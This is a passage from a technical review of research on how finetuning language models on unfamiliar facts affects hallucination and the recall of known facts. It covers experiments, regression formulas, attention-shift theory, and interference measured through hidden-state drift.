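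The most extreme training set contained only Unknown facts. At early stopping, the model trained on it answered 95.6 percent of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, about 3 points fewer than a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts. After 50 epochs, it answered 55.8 percent correctly. Training on thousands of Unknown facts had little effect on the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown questions until it had memorized the Unknown facts. Arpit and colleagues saw the same pattern in image networks trained on random labels. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

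Gekhman and colleagues updated every parameter during finetuning, and the model then gave wrong answers to some questions it had previously answered correctly. This is evidence against the objection that finetuning every parameter is just more pretraining and so cannot teach a model to give false answers.

### What the regression can show

To describe the relationship more exactly, Gekhman and colleagues recorded three numbers after each epoch of every run: test accuracy, the number of Known training pairs the model had fitted, and the number of Unknown pairs it had fitted. They then estimated a linear formula:

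accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted Known / 6,142) − 8.3 × (fitted Unknown / 6,142)

The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For the half-and-half mixture, it predicts 40.1 percent accuracy at early stopping, assuming the model has by then fitted all the Known pairs and a tenth of the Unknown ones, and 36.4 percent once the model has fitted everything. The predicted fall of 3.7 points is close to the actual 4.2, although both predicted scores are between 2 and 3 points too low.

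The high R² is less impressive than it looks because successive epochs of one run are not independent measurements. A model also fits the Known pairs early, so from then on the number of fitted Unknown pairs partly tracks how long training has run. The Unknown coefficient would therefore include the effect of anything else that changes during training, such as the distance of the parameters from their starting values. The two coefficients cannot be estimated separately from fully trained models, since their Known and Unknown shares add up to one. These models show only that replacing an all-Unknown set with an all-Known one adds about 15.6 points.

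In the deletion experiment, 50 epochs on Known facts alone did almost no harm, so long training by itself does not explain the damage. The experiment does not show whether the damage comes from memorizing the Unknown facts or from the many large updates the model makes while memorizing them, because the two increase together in these runs.

### Questions of a kind the model never trained on

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the models on seven relations that were absent from training, including who founded a company and who wrote a book. They left out five others that overlapped with the training relations, such as where someone died, which may depend on the same knowledge as where they were born. On the new relations, the coefficients were +3.2 for fitted Known pairs and −3.0 for fitted Unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations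 used in training.

Training on unfamiliar towns made the model worse at naming founders it knew. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned a habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. This is close to Schulman's conjecture, but test accuracy cannot confirm this explanation, because general damage to the parameters would also lower scores on unrelated questions.

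The label-noise comparison does not straightforwardly predict this spread either, since Nakkiran and Bansal's network made its extra errors mostly on the mislabeled cats.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, suggest how learning to guess could make a model answer wrongly about facts it knows. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can recall something about that person or take a shortcut and name a common occupation, such as actor. Training on unfamiliar facts strengthens the shortcut because the model has little to recall. The shortcut can later override a fact that the model holds only weakly.

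They proved that this can happen in a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention weights determine how much each word of the question affects the answer. Training on weakly stored facts can shift attention from the person's name to the words that indicate the kind of answer wanted. The model then no longer uses the fact, even though it is still stored in the parameters.

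In the simulations, every fact used in finetuning had also appeared in pretraining. Finetuning on the rarest facts gave accuracy about 10 percent lower than finetuning on the most common ones, and longer pretraining narrowed the gap. Finetuning on correct answers can therefore harm accuracy even when the facts are not entirely new to the model.

### The cleanest data are not the best

If unknown facts are noise, the cleanest training set contains only facts the model already knows perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with training sets each drawn from a single SliCK category, plus one with the dataset's natural mixture, about a third of which is Unknown. The table gives the percentage of test questions each finetuned model answered correctly.

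| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

MaybeKnown facts, which the base model got right with some prompts and wrong with others, made better training data than HighlyKnown facts. Most of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy at early stopping was 69.9 percent after training on MaybeKnown facts and 60.1 percent after training on HighlyKnown ones. Training on MaybeKnown facts did not measurably reduce accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. The natural mixture did as well as the MaybeKnown set at early stopping, despite its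 many Unknown facts, and fell behind only with longer training.

This contradicts the strict form of the fifth prediction. A likely reason is that a HighlyKnown answer already has a high probability, so training on it produces small updates and teaches the model little beyond the format. The model can also produce a MaybeKnown answer, so that example is signal rather than noise, but the model still has something to learn about retrieving the answer. The comparison to label noise helps identify which examples might do damage, but not how much the model learns from the harmless ones.

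WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model produced only occasionally, cause an intermediate amount of harm. After 50 epochs of finetuning on them, the model answered 73.5 percent of HighlyKnown questions correctly. The harm therefore seems to grow gradually as facts become less familiar, with no sharp boundary at Unknown.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage from training on half-known facts in two Llama-3 models. The researchers sorted questions about places into five groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, then trained on 1,920 questions from one group at a time. Llama-3-8B averaged 57.5 percent accuracy across the five groups of test questions after training on facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. It averaged 53.9 percent after training on the facts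 it knew best and 45.5 percent after training on facts it had never got right. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 54.9, 51.8 and 40.8 percent, in the same order.

In experiments on real models, Ghosal and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of three datasets. The better-known half led to scores 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 6 points higher on PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, and 4 points higher on EntityQuestions. It also did at least as well as the full data. These results don't necessarily favor the best-known facts, since HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts together made up 49 percent of Gekhman and colleagues' labeled training questions, and a better-known half could well include many facts of the most useful kind. On MMLU, though, the best-known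 30 percent beat the full dataset by up to 2.5 points, which does suggest an advantage for the best-known facts.

### Wrong answers that the model believes

Gekhman and colleagues used one model, answers of a few words, and no other tasks in the training data. They scored answers by exact match, though they found that these scores closely followed a more lenient measure of word overlap. Using one model is now the least serious of these limits. Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, saw a similar late decline, of about 15 points, in open models from two other families. Most of this research still uses short answers, so it provides little evidence about essays or long explanations.

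In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They trained Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2 for three epochs, either on questions the base model had answered correctly or on questions it had got wrong, with the correct answers given in both cases. Training on the questions the model had answered correctly led to higher scores in all 48 comparisons, by an average of 11 points on questions from the same dataset and about 15 points on MMLU.

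Ren and colleagues also took the questions that the base model had got wrong and replaced each correct answer with the model's own wrong one. Every label in this training set was noise by the usual definition, yet the models trained on it beat the models trained on the correct answers in 45 of the 48 comparisons. On MMLU's history questions, Llama-2-13B scored 46.1 percent after training on correct answers to questions it had got wrong, 64.1 percent after training on its own wrong answers, and 68.3 percent after training on questions it had already got right.

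This supports the idea that whether a label acts as noise depends more on the model than on whether the label is true. But it doesn't quite test unknown facts. A model that picks the wrong option may have learned nothing about the answer, or it may have learned something false that the correct answer contradicts. An unknown fact such as an obscure person's birthplace usually doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

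When Ren and colleagues put the necessary facts into the prompt, much of the harm disappeared. The harm therefore came largely from having to supply the answer from memory rather than from the difficulty of the questions. They also found that training data that agreed more closely with the model's knowledge did not always give better results, which is consistent with the MaybeKnown result.

### Model size and training length

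There is less support for the claim that harm appears only after long training. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They trained the base model on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, so they could be sure which facts it had seen. They used half of the 2,000 for finetuning and half for testing, and kept the remaining 1,000 as unknowns.

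The baseline model trained on familiar people for all four attributes. Each comparison model trained on unfamiliar people for one attribute, such as university, and on familiar people for the other three. The table shows how much accuracy the comparison models lost, as a percentage of the baseline's accuracy. The last column uses real facts from Wikidata.

| Model | Epochs | Same attribute | Other attributes | Real facts |
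|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 51.9 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 53.5 | 1.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 48.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 49.8 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 80.6 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 74.0 | 2.6 | 9.7 |

The two largest models' performance fell the most on the affected attribute, even though they trained for only one epoch at half the usual learning rate.

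For the smallest Qwen model, the loss on that attribute was as large after one epoch as after 20. But the model had learned only about half of the unfamiliar answers after three epochs, and it needed up to 20 to learn more than 95 percent of them. If the harm increased with memorization, it should have grown over that period.

Part of the explanation may be that the comparison models were not trained to recall the affected attribute for familiar people. Some of the gap to the baseline would then reflect this missing training rather than damage from unfamiliar people. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the familiar people, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unfamiliar people became the majority. When they also removed the remaining familiar people, accuracy fell severely even with a small number of unfamiliar ones. They found the same patterns with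 real facts from EntityQuestions.

Gekhman and colleagues spread their Unknown facts across all 12 relations, so in most of their mixtures the model also practiced recalling known facts of the same kind. That may be why early stopping protected their model so well. The damage was concentrated in one attribute, which also resembles Nakkiran and Bansal's result with mislabeled cats, since a model can easily recognize questions about universities as a group.

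Dang and colleagues also ran the questions and answers together as plain text and trained on them as in pretraining. This did not prevent the model from losing accuracy on known facts, and in this case the damage did grow with the number of updates. With 16 examples per update, training on unfamiliar birth years reduced accuracy on known birth years from 65.5 to 56.0 percent. With one example per update, and so many more updates, accuracy was 41.9 percent after training on known birth years and 1.9 percent after training on unfamiliar ones.

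Ye and colleagues' results also cast doubt on memorization as the cause. After one epoch on 1,920 facts it had never got right, Llama-3-8B scored about 9 points lower than after training on 240 such facts, even though it had fitted only 17 percent of the 1,920. With half-known facts, the larger training set made little difference.

One epoch can still include many updates, however. Ye and colleagues used eight examples per update, so one pass through 1,920 questions took 240 updates. Gekhman and colleagues used 128 examples per update and needed five epochs to reach the same number of updates. The 17 percent also amounts to about 320 memorized facts, compared with about 30 in the smaller set. The third prediction therefore holds as a rough correlation, but repeated large updates may damage a model well before it has memorized most of the answers.

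### Adding facts through a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap and popular alternative to updating every parameter. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so they contain few numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used this setting to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts over ten epochs. Before and after training, they asked the model 21,036 questions, including the ones it was learning, and sorted the facts into three of the SliCK categories.

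| New facts | Rate of moves to a better category | Rate of moves to a worse category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.245 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.172 |
| 500 | 0.096 | 0.195 |
| 3,000 | 0.222 | 0.235 |

Even an adapter this small learned all 500 facts, and 98 percent of 3,000, but the model lost more than it gained at every size. The losses were worst with ten new facts, rather than rising steadily with the number of new facts as a simple noise account would suggest. The model trained on ten lost the most because it had begun to repeat itself, giving fewer than half as many different answers as before and naming Alençon, a town in France, 9,393 times.

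Mixing in facts that the model already knew did not always reduce losses. With ten new facts, adding ten known ones for each reduced the rate of losses from 0.245 to 0.158. With a single new fact, the same addition raised it from 0.053 to 0.118. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from finetuning itself, but the study has no run on known facts alone to show how much. With 3,000 new facts and ten known ones for each, the rate of losses fell to 0.149, but the adapter learned only 48 percent of the new facts, which fits the view that a model loses more known facts when it memorizes more new ones.

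The gains may also be smaller than they look. In the run with 500 new facts and one known fact for each, 748 facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown. For 79 percent of them, the correct answer was also the answer to one of the new training questions. Many questions in the dataset share an answer, such as London, so a model that answers "London" more often after training will consistently get some questions about places right without having learned the facts. Another 802 facts moved from HighlyKnown to Unknown, and in 23 percent of these cases the model gave an answer from the new facts instead.

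Pletenev and colleagues did not test early stopping and used a learning rate 100 times that of Gekhman and colleagues. Stopping earlier or using a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's existing knowledge. In a smaller set of runs, the quality of Mistral-7B also dropped sharply between one and ten new facts, then recovered slightly at 100.

The adapter also made Llama less likely to decline questions it could not answer. Before training, it declined 3,189 of the questions, or 15 percent. After training on one new fact it declined 758, and after training on ten it declined none. Practice at giving short answers could have caused this drop even if the model had already known every fact.

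## Controlled experiments: what a finetuned model says when it does not know

The fourth prediction, about fabrication, is that a model's answers to new unknown questions should follow the distribution of the unknown targets in its finetuning data. Testing this requires changing those targets, keeping the rest of the training the same, and checking whether the answers change too.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023.

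### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

Kang and colleagues reason that a model struggles to find the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response such questions get. They call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples.

Here sᵢ is the target of example i and L is the loss. With cross-entropy, P_unf is how often each target occurs among the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that the finetuned model would default to this distribution on unfamiliar test questions.

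They used two datasets and measured familiarity with the base model. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, a question was unfamiliar if the loss on the correct letter was above 0.36, meaning the model gave that letter a probability below about 70 percent. On TriviaQA, which has short-answer trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. Both cutoffs are much looser than SliCK's Unknown category, and the model would often get some of these "unfamiliar" questions right. However, they used the cutoffs only to decide how to treat the training examples, and reported test results by degree of unfamiliarity.

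| Dataset | Targets for familiar questions | Targets for unfamiliar questions | Answers as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | A, B, C and D equally often | Approached 25 percent for each letter |
| MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | Half B, half C | Approached 50 percent B and 50 percent C |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | Correct answers | More wrong answers |
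| TriviaQA | Correct answers | "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers, some "I don't know" | Correct answers, some "I don't know" | No change with familiarity |

Both MMLU models still favored the correct letter on familiar questions. They differed only in the targets of their unfamiliar training examples, so those targets must have caused the difference in their guesses. Average accuracy would not have revealed this difference. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that guesses evenly is right 25 percent of the time. A model that guesses only B and C is right on half of the B and C questions and none of the others, which is also 25 percent overall.

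The last row of the table is a control. Its training set had as many "I don't know" targets as the one for the row above, but they did not depend on whether the question was familiar. This model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, so the model in the row above had learned when to decline, not just how often. To do so, it must have had some internal signal of which questions it could answer.

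These results support the fourth prediction, and the MMLU experiment comes closest to testing it numerically. The blind guess is simpler than the best guess the theory describes, though, because it ignores the question. For MMLU this makes little difference, since a question offers few clues to the correct letter unless the model knows something about the answer. In TriviaQA, a model that ignored the question might name a singer when asked for a river. Under the theory, the model should use whatever clues it has and name a common river. Kang and colleagues counted wrong answers on TriviaQA but did not check whether particular wrong answers appeared as often as the theory predicts.

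Ordinary neural networks also move toward a predictable output as their inputs become less like the training data. Kang and colleagues note that this default output reflects the whole training set in those networks. In a finetuned language model, it mainly reflects the unfamiliar examples, because pretraining has already given the model a better way to answer the familiar ones. They found similar defaults after reinforcement learning and in reward models, but did not resolve how models respond to only partly familiar questions.

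### How a model can learn to ignore the name

A default answer does little damage to known facts if the model uses it only when it knows nothing better. The shortcut theory of Ghosal and colleagues describes how it could spread to questions the model could answer. Their one-layer transformer reads two tokens, the subject (such as a person's name) and the type of question (such as "occupation"). The score of each possible answer y is

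score(y) = a × N(y) + (1 − a) × Q(y),

where N(y) is the score that the name contributes, Q(y) is the score that the question type contributes, and a is the share of attention on the name. Finetuning then works as follows:

1. Pretraining has stored some facts more strongly than others. Ghosal and colleagues define a fact's salience as the score N that the name gives to the correct answer, and prove that it grows with the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining.
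2. The question type favors a generic answer. "Occupation", for example, raises the score of "actor" whoever the person is.
3. For each training example, the gradient shifts attention toward whichever token does more to correct the model's prediction. When the fact is weakly stored, this is often the question type.
4. The same question-type token appears in every question about occupations, so the shift reduces attention to every name, including those of people the model knows well.
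5. Once attention to names is low enough, the generic answer wins, although the correct one is still stored.

In a hypothetical example, "occupation" adds 2 more points to the score of "actor" than to the score of the correct answer, and a name adds nothing to the score of "actor". One person's occupation has a salience of 3, and another's has 8.

| Attention on the name | Score from the weaker fact | Score from the stronger fact | Advantage of "actor" | Result |
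|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Both answers right |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | Weaker fact lost |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.7 | Both facts lost |

Training on well-known facts instead raises attention to all names. This may explain why, in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments on real models, finetuning on a random half of the training data worked almost as well as finetuning on the best-known half. When they finetuned an actual one-layer transformer, attention to the question type eventually approached 1 and accuracy fell steeply.

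They also designed a test in which the training answers could not explain the result. They took PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations, and kept only those with the most common answer in each category (the USA, soccer and actor). They then split these questions into two training sets by the popularity of the subject. One set included a question about the occupation of Vanessa Angel, a fairly well-known actor, and the other included the same question about Edwin Wallock, a very obscure one. The test questions all had other answers.

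The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4 percent for the model trained on obscure ones. Without finetuning, the model answered 20.1 percent correctly, so even the obscure examples helped overall. The two finetuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects but differed on less popular ones, as one would expect if weakly stored facts are lost first.

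This experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that unfamiliar answers do harm because they are noise. A model that ignored the names and always answered "actor" to questions about occupations would fit either training set perfectly. The question type determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero and there is nothing unpredictable to memorize. The obscure examples still led to worse results, which suggests that they can teach a model to rely on a default answer without acting as noise. Counting how many wrong test answers were "actor", "soccer" or "USA" would have tested this more directly than measuring accuracy.

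Early stopping did not remove the effect either. Ghosal and colleagues chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point separately for each training set. On MMLU history questions, Llama-2-7B scored 61.4 percent after training on the more familiar half of the data, 55.6 percent after training on the less familiar half, and 58.8 percent after training on all of it.

### Attention in larger models

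In Llama-2-7B, training on obscure subjects reduced attention to the subject's name in all but the first few layers. Dang and colleagues found the same in newer models with up to 32 billion parameters, using their invented people. They measured attention to the person's name as the model produced the first token of the answer. As the share of unfamiliar people in the training data rose, attention to names and accuracy on known people both fell.

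Dang and colleagues tested whether changes in attention cause the errors by penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs during finetuning. The penalty substantially reduced the loss of accuracy, both on the affected attribute and on real facts from Wikidata. But on the real facts, attention to names fell further than without the penalty, even though accuracy improved. Dang and colleagues explain that training on known facts normally raises attention to names, and the penalty prevents this too. The results support the idea that changes in the attention layers help cause the errors, but attention to the name is at best a rough measure of what goes wrong.

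They also tested which questions the damage spreads to. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, then varied the wording and the meaning of the test questions.

| Test question compared with the training question | Average loss of accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Same question | 25.6 |
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8 |
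| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different words, same meaning | 6.7 |
| Different words, different meaning | 5.9 |

The damage carries over to a question about whether the year is even, which has a different meaning but nearly the same wording. It mostly disappears when the original question is reworded. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' account, in which the words that indicate the type of question trigger the default.

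### Fitting noise or learning a default

A model that guesses "actor" as the occupation of someone it doesn't know has not necessarily learned anything wrong. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) points out that a model has to guess when a fact is missing from its training data, and that a good model makes an educated guess. On this view, finetuning correctly teaches the model the best available policy for unfamiliar questions, and the model fabricates because its training data contain no examples of declining to answer.

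Alternatively, the model may memorize individual answers, as a network memorizes wrong labels, and its behavior on new questions may be a side effect. Kang and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks that have memorized noisy labels also reproduce the label frequencies on new inputs. Whether or not the model memorized individual answers, its responses to new questions would therefore match the unfamiliar targets on average.

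They would differ on single questions. In the earlier example with four towns, a model that has learned the default gives every new person probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model whose guesses come from memorization might give 0.97 to town A for 40 people out of 100, 0.97 to B for another 30, and so on. Averaged over the 100 people, the two look almost the same, but their losses are very different. The default has a loss of 1.28 nats, the lowest possible without the facts. The confident guesses match the true town only 30 percent of the time, so their average loss is

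0.3 × (−log 0.97) + 0.7 × (−log 0.01) ≈ 3.23 nats.

The most useful measurement is therefore the loss on new unknown questions during training. If the loss stays at the entropy of the answers, the model has learned a default, whereas a rise well above that means the model has become confident without reason, as it would if it were fitting noise.

*How do language models learn facts?* offers evidence of this kind from a small transformer trained from scratch on invented biographies. The loss on people in the training data first fell to the entropy of the answers and stayed there for a while. At that stage the model had learned which birthplaces were common but not who was born where. As it then began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who were not in that data.

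During the initial phase, the model also attended little to names. The experimenters took attention patterns from different stages of training and imposed them on a new model. Patterns from early in training, when the model was mainly learning which answers were common, slowed the learning of individual facts more than an untrained network's patterns did. A pretrained language model can already recall facts before finetuning, so its learning could follow a different order.

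Testing whether the lost facts are easy to recover is another way to separate the two explanations. A learned default only hides them, so a little training on recalling other facts should bring them back. Dang and colleagues finetuned a model first on unfamiliar people and then on familiar ones, who made up 20 percent of the data. On known people who appeared in neither group, its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on familiar people, and higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. Accuracy also improved substantially on an attribute that the final examples did not cover. Since those examples contained none of the tested facts, the model must have kept many of the facts it seemed to have lost.

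Some evidence also suggests that memorizing noise need not do much harm. Li, Consul and colleagues (2024), in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, finetuned Llama 3 and Mistral models for about 100 epochs on questions whose answers they had replaced with random 32-character strings. The models memorized the strings but still answered unrelated questions mostly as before. The evidence is weak because it comes from a company presenting its own memorization method and rests largely on sample answers. Random strings also look nothing like ordinary answers, which probably makes it easier for a model to keep them separate.

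These experiments suggest that a learned default is the main source of fabrication and that memorization makes the guesses more confident. A default can also explain why harm sometimes appears after a single epoch, as it did in Dang and colleagues' models, long before the model has memorized most of the unfamiliar answers. It explains less well why Gekhman and colleagues' model kept nearly all of its known facts until late in training, even when every training example was unknown. The comparison to label noise still holds statistically, since a learner that cannot predict its labels does best by learning their frequencies, but it is weaker in treating memorization of those labels as the cause of the harm.

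### Defaults in newer models

Two studies from 2026 looked for default answers in models that developers had already finetuned. Neither changed the finetuning data, so they cannot show where the defaults came from. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 3,000 questions about invented subjects, covering 15 relations, to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' answers included the United States for the country Tedoso Hall is in and Scorpius for the constellation that contains the star Bolo-03459.

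Lu and colleagues suspected that models invent answers more readily when a simple rule connects subjects to answers. Each model represents a subject and an answer internally as lists of numbers, s and o. For each relation, they used real facts to fit the rule

ô = Ws + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. They then measured how much closer ô was than s to the true answer o on facts they had held back. Relations that the rule fitted well, such as the country of a landmark, led to more invented answers. Relations that it fitted poorly, such as the head of a company, led to more refusals. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, and was 0.58 in a model with 123 billion parameters.

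The pattern may arise simply because some relations have a few very common answers, which makes guessing easy. Lu and colleagues could not fully separate this from the effect of linearity. Either way, their results show that the same model refuses more often for some relations than for others, which cannot be explained by Kang and colleagues' blind guess, a single response distribution for all unfamiliar questions.

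Common associations can override facts that a model knows, including in the larger commercial models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. One described a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model had to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that follows the usual association between relativity and Einstein wrongly chooses Einstein.

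Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent when the models had to choose between the names alone. In many of the cases where a model erred, it answered correctly when Hu and colleagues asked about the deciding fact separately. These errors resemble those about the hidden facts in Ghosal and colleagues' theory more than fabrication about unfamiliar people, since the model knew the deciding fact but gave the more familiar answer.

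## Synthetic facts and internal measurements: interference as a rival explanation

A learned default accounts better for fabrication than for factual forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations of the forgetting.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Which known facts suffer |
|---|---|---|
| A learned habit of answering | Every unknown target rewards the model for answering without knowledge, so it relies less on what it knows | Known facts in general, whatever the new facts are about |
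| Limited capacity | The parameters can hold only so many facts, and new ones displace old ones | Known facts in general, and more of them as new facts accumulate |
| Interference | The network stores facts about similar subjects in overlapping ways, so a change to one disturbs its neighbors | Facts about subjects that resemble the new ones |

The habit explanation is Schulman's conjecture applied to facts that the model knows. Habit, a capacity limit and interference could all operate at once, but an experiment can distinguish them by varying the number of new facts independently of their resemblance to old ones. The third prediction drawn from label noise, that harm increases with the number of unknown targets memorized, concerns only the number, so it fits a habit or a capacity limit better than interference.

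### Known facts fall as new ones go in

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations, such as a place's country and a work's language. They tested it on other HighlyKnown facts from the same relations. The base model reliably knew these held-out facts, so wrong answers after finetuning measure forgetting directly.

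Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 percent in the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. A model trained only on the known half of the data finished at 96 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ended at about 85 percent with the Unknown facts and at 95 to 97 percent without them.

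Accuracy fell more on facts that the base model knew less firmly. In the smallest model, it dropped from about 64 to 43 percent on MaybeKnown questions. The pattern was different for WeaklyKnown questions, which the base model answered correctly 15 to 17 percent of the time. Training on the full mixture left accuracy at about 14 percent, but training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced it to 4 or 5 percent. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts makes weakly known ones harder to recall. Unknown targets evidently do not harm every kind of knowledge, and training without them can also do harm.

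### Invented towns and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of the number of new facts separately from the effect of their resemblance to known ones. They invented places and assigned each one to a real country at random. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the countries and the training procedure were the same for both, and the number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million.

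In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90 percent of the known training questions. Its accuracy on held-out facts depended on the names. It fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but 0 to 4 points with identifiers at every scale.

Gekhman and colleagues' experiment left open whether memorizing unknown facts does harm by itself or through the many large updates it requires. Learning the identifiers involved both memorization and many large updates, because the model had no way to predict their countries. It memorized the countries of a million identifiers and still kept nearly all its old facts. This result is also hard to reconcile with a simple capacity limit, since a fairly small model evidently had room for a million more facts.

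Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before finetuning, they compared the model's internal representations of the names with those of real cities. Each representation is a vector, and they measured the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The table shows how much accuracy fell after training on 10,000 facts of each kind.

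| Invented names | Average similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The kind of answer made little difference to the size of the fall. With a million facts, name-like places caused falls of 38 to 41 points whether their countries were real, invented from pieces of country names, or replaced by random labels. Identifiers caused falls of about 4 points with all three kinds of answer.

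Using invented towns could exaggerate the effect. A real town's name often hints at its country, and a model can use that hint when its memory of the town is weak. Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries at random, so the name-like places taught the model that such hints are worthless, which could damage its recall of real places. Identifiers contain no such hints for the model to unlearn. Random assignment also makes the invented facts more like ordinary label noise than real unknown facts are, because the answers conflict with a pattern the model has learned elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts out of concern that they might behave differently from real ones.

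The contrast also counts only against a learned habit that ignores the question, not against every kind of learned habit. A language model can tell Loc_fcfb46ee from Milan, as Nakkiran and Bansal's network could tell cats from other animals, so it could learn to guess only for identifiers. It has far fewer cues for telling a realistic invented name like Bergadena from a real one. A habit that spreads to whatever resembles the unfamiliar examples would therefore also cause more forgetting as the invented names became more realistic.

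The wrong answers could help distinguish this habit of guessing from interference. Under interference, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries of the invented places whose names it represents most similarly, whereas a habit of guessing should lead it to answers that are common in the training data.

### Movement inside the network

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the disturbance in the network's hidden states, the vectors that it computes for each token at each layer. For every held-out question, they took the vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 14 of 28, and compared it with the vector from before finetuning:

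drift at step t = average of [1 − cos(H₀(x), Hₜ(x))]

H₀(x) is the vector for subject x before finetuning, Hₜ(x) is the vector after t steps, and the average is over the held-out facts. Drift is zero if no vector has changed direction.

With 10,000 new facts, drift rose to about 5 percent in the first epoch for both kinds of names, probably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed near 5 percent (a turn of roughly 18 degrees) for identifiers but rose to about 11 percent (roughly 27 degrees) for name-like places. Self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's outputs, kept drift near 5 percent for name-like places and prevented most of the forgetting.

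The cosine between pairs of held-out subjects changed by about 0.07 on average, so the subjects did not simply move together. They also moved away from the invented places, with the average cosine between the two groups falling by about 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues infer that the network formed separate clusters for the new names and displaced nearby old ones. The measurements fit interference well, but they do not establish that the movement causes the forgetting. That would require moving the vectors directly and checking whether recall fails.

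### Why similar subjects disturb each other

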